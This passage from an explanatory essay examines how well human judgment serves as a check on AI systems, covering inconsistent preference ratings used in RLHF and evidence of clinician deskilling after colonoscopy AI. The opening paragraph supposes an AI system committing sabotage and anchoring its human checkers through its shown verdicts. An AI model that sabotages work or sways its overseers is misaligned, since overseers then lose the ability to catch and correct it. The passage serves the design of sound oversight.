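Of the three arguments, this one depends least on human accuracy, because a person who is right less often than the AI can still expose sabotage if they judge by themselves. Anchoring also damages this argument most, because if people see the suspect system's verdict before they decide, the system can influence the check meant to catch it. A second AI system could do some of the checking, but it may have the same faults because of similar training.

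Jain and colleagues also raise a problem for their own field. Researchers need answers they can treat as correct to know whether people still add anything, and those answers usually come from experts. Such answers will be harder to get as AI systems approach or pass the experts. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may already be the case for moral questions.

### Ratings made up on the spot

Both positions assume that people who judge without a suggestion already have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse. He found that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a view only when asked,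 and the wording of the question affects that view.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two public datasets with scores up to 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, sometimes the same answer more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

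Some of the inconsistencies are hard to defend. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. In other cases the person may have had good reasons for both scores. One rater scored the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one day and evasive the next.

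The researchers classified 44 inconsistent scores for identical PRISM items and judged that in 57% of them the rater had no real preference. That percentage applies only to these cases, which they had selected for their inconsistency. When two PluriHarms items meant the same thing, their scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time. PRISM raters look less stable, since the median rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of the similar pairs they had scored themselves. The rate across all pairs was 20%, which is compatible with the median if raters with many pairs were more consistent.

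Ghafouri and colleagues' more troubling claim is that rater inconsistency skews harm scores in one direction. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency does skew scores, averaging over more raters won't remove the skew. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

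None of this makes a model's suggestion a better source of human preferences. People with no opinion are probably the easiest to anchor, and Wu's participants often defended an answer they had rejected, which suggests that such people are common. Suggestions can also hide the lack of a real preference. The usual test for a real preference is to ask the same question again later, but a rater who copies the same suggestion both times will pass, so projects need to run the test without suggestions.

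The criticism matters more for some of Coyne's roles than for others. A medicine has a correct dose whether or not raters have an opinion about it, but a survey of community standards is worth little if many of the answers are arbitrary. People with authority to decide may not need a view beforehand, just as jurors don't need one before a trial. They do need time and information to form one, and a company that supplies the information through its own model is again suggesting answers to them.

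The criticism also applies to AI raters, because developers train and test them on human ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say verifiable rewards may make human preferences less important, but note that preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They recommend repeating or rewording a small subset of questions to see which answers stay the same. A project that already collects blind labels could do this at little extra cost.

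### Whether reliance erodes the skill to judge alone

To act as an independent check, people also have to stay good at judging without help. The best-known evidence that AI use erodes this ability comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

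Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. The clinics performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the periods and that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The clinics with the best results beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if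 some of their earlier success was luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the medical literature and found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors in the two studies found at least one growth. The Norwegian figures count growths of any type, but only those of 5 mm or more, so the levels can't be compared between countries.

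| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. But its confidence intervals exclude a relative decline as large as the Polish one.

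The studies' different designs may explain their different results. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they had no AI to rely on, which sounds more like a lapse in attention than a loss of ability.

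The Polish study is most relevant to projects where the same raters alternate between assisted and blind items. If they pay less attention to the blind items, those labels will be worse than labels from people who never see suggestions, though both will look equally independent. This effect can also bias experiments. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of colonoscopy software may exaggerate its benefits if using the software has made doctors' unassisted work worse. In Poland, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it in the same months, but no better than doctors had done before AI was introduced. A study that has the same raters work with and without suggestions could likewise make the suggestions look more helpful than they are.

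The comparison is limited because a doctor watching live video can miss a growth by briefly looking at the wrong part of the screen, while a rater can usually reread a sentence. Many raters are also new to the task, so they have less skill to lose and more room to improve. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, but the study had no group that never used the AI assistant, so we can't tell whether the assistant helped or slowed that improvement. A project can check for either effect by regularly giving its assisted raters a few blind items with known answers and comparing their results with those of raters who always work blind.
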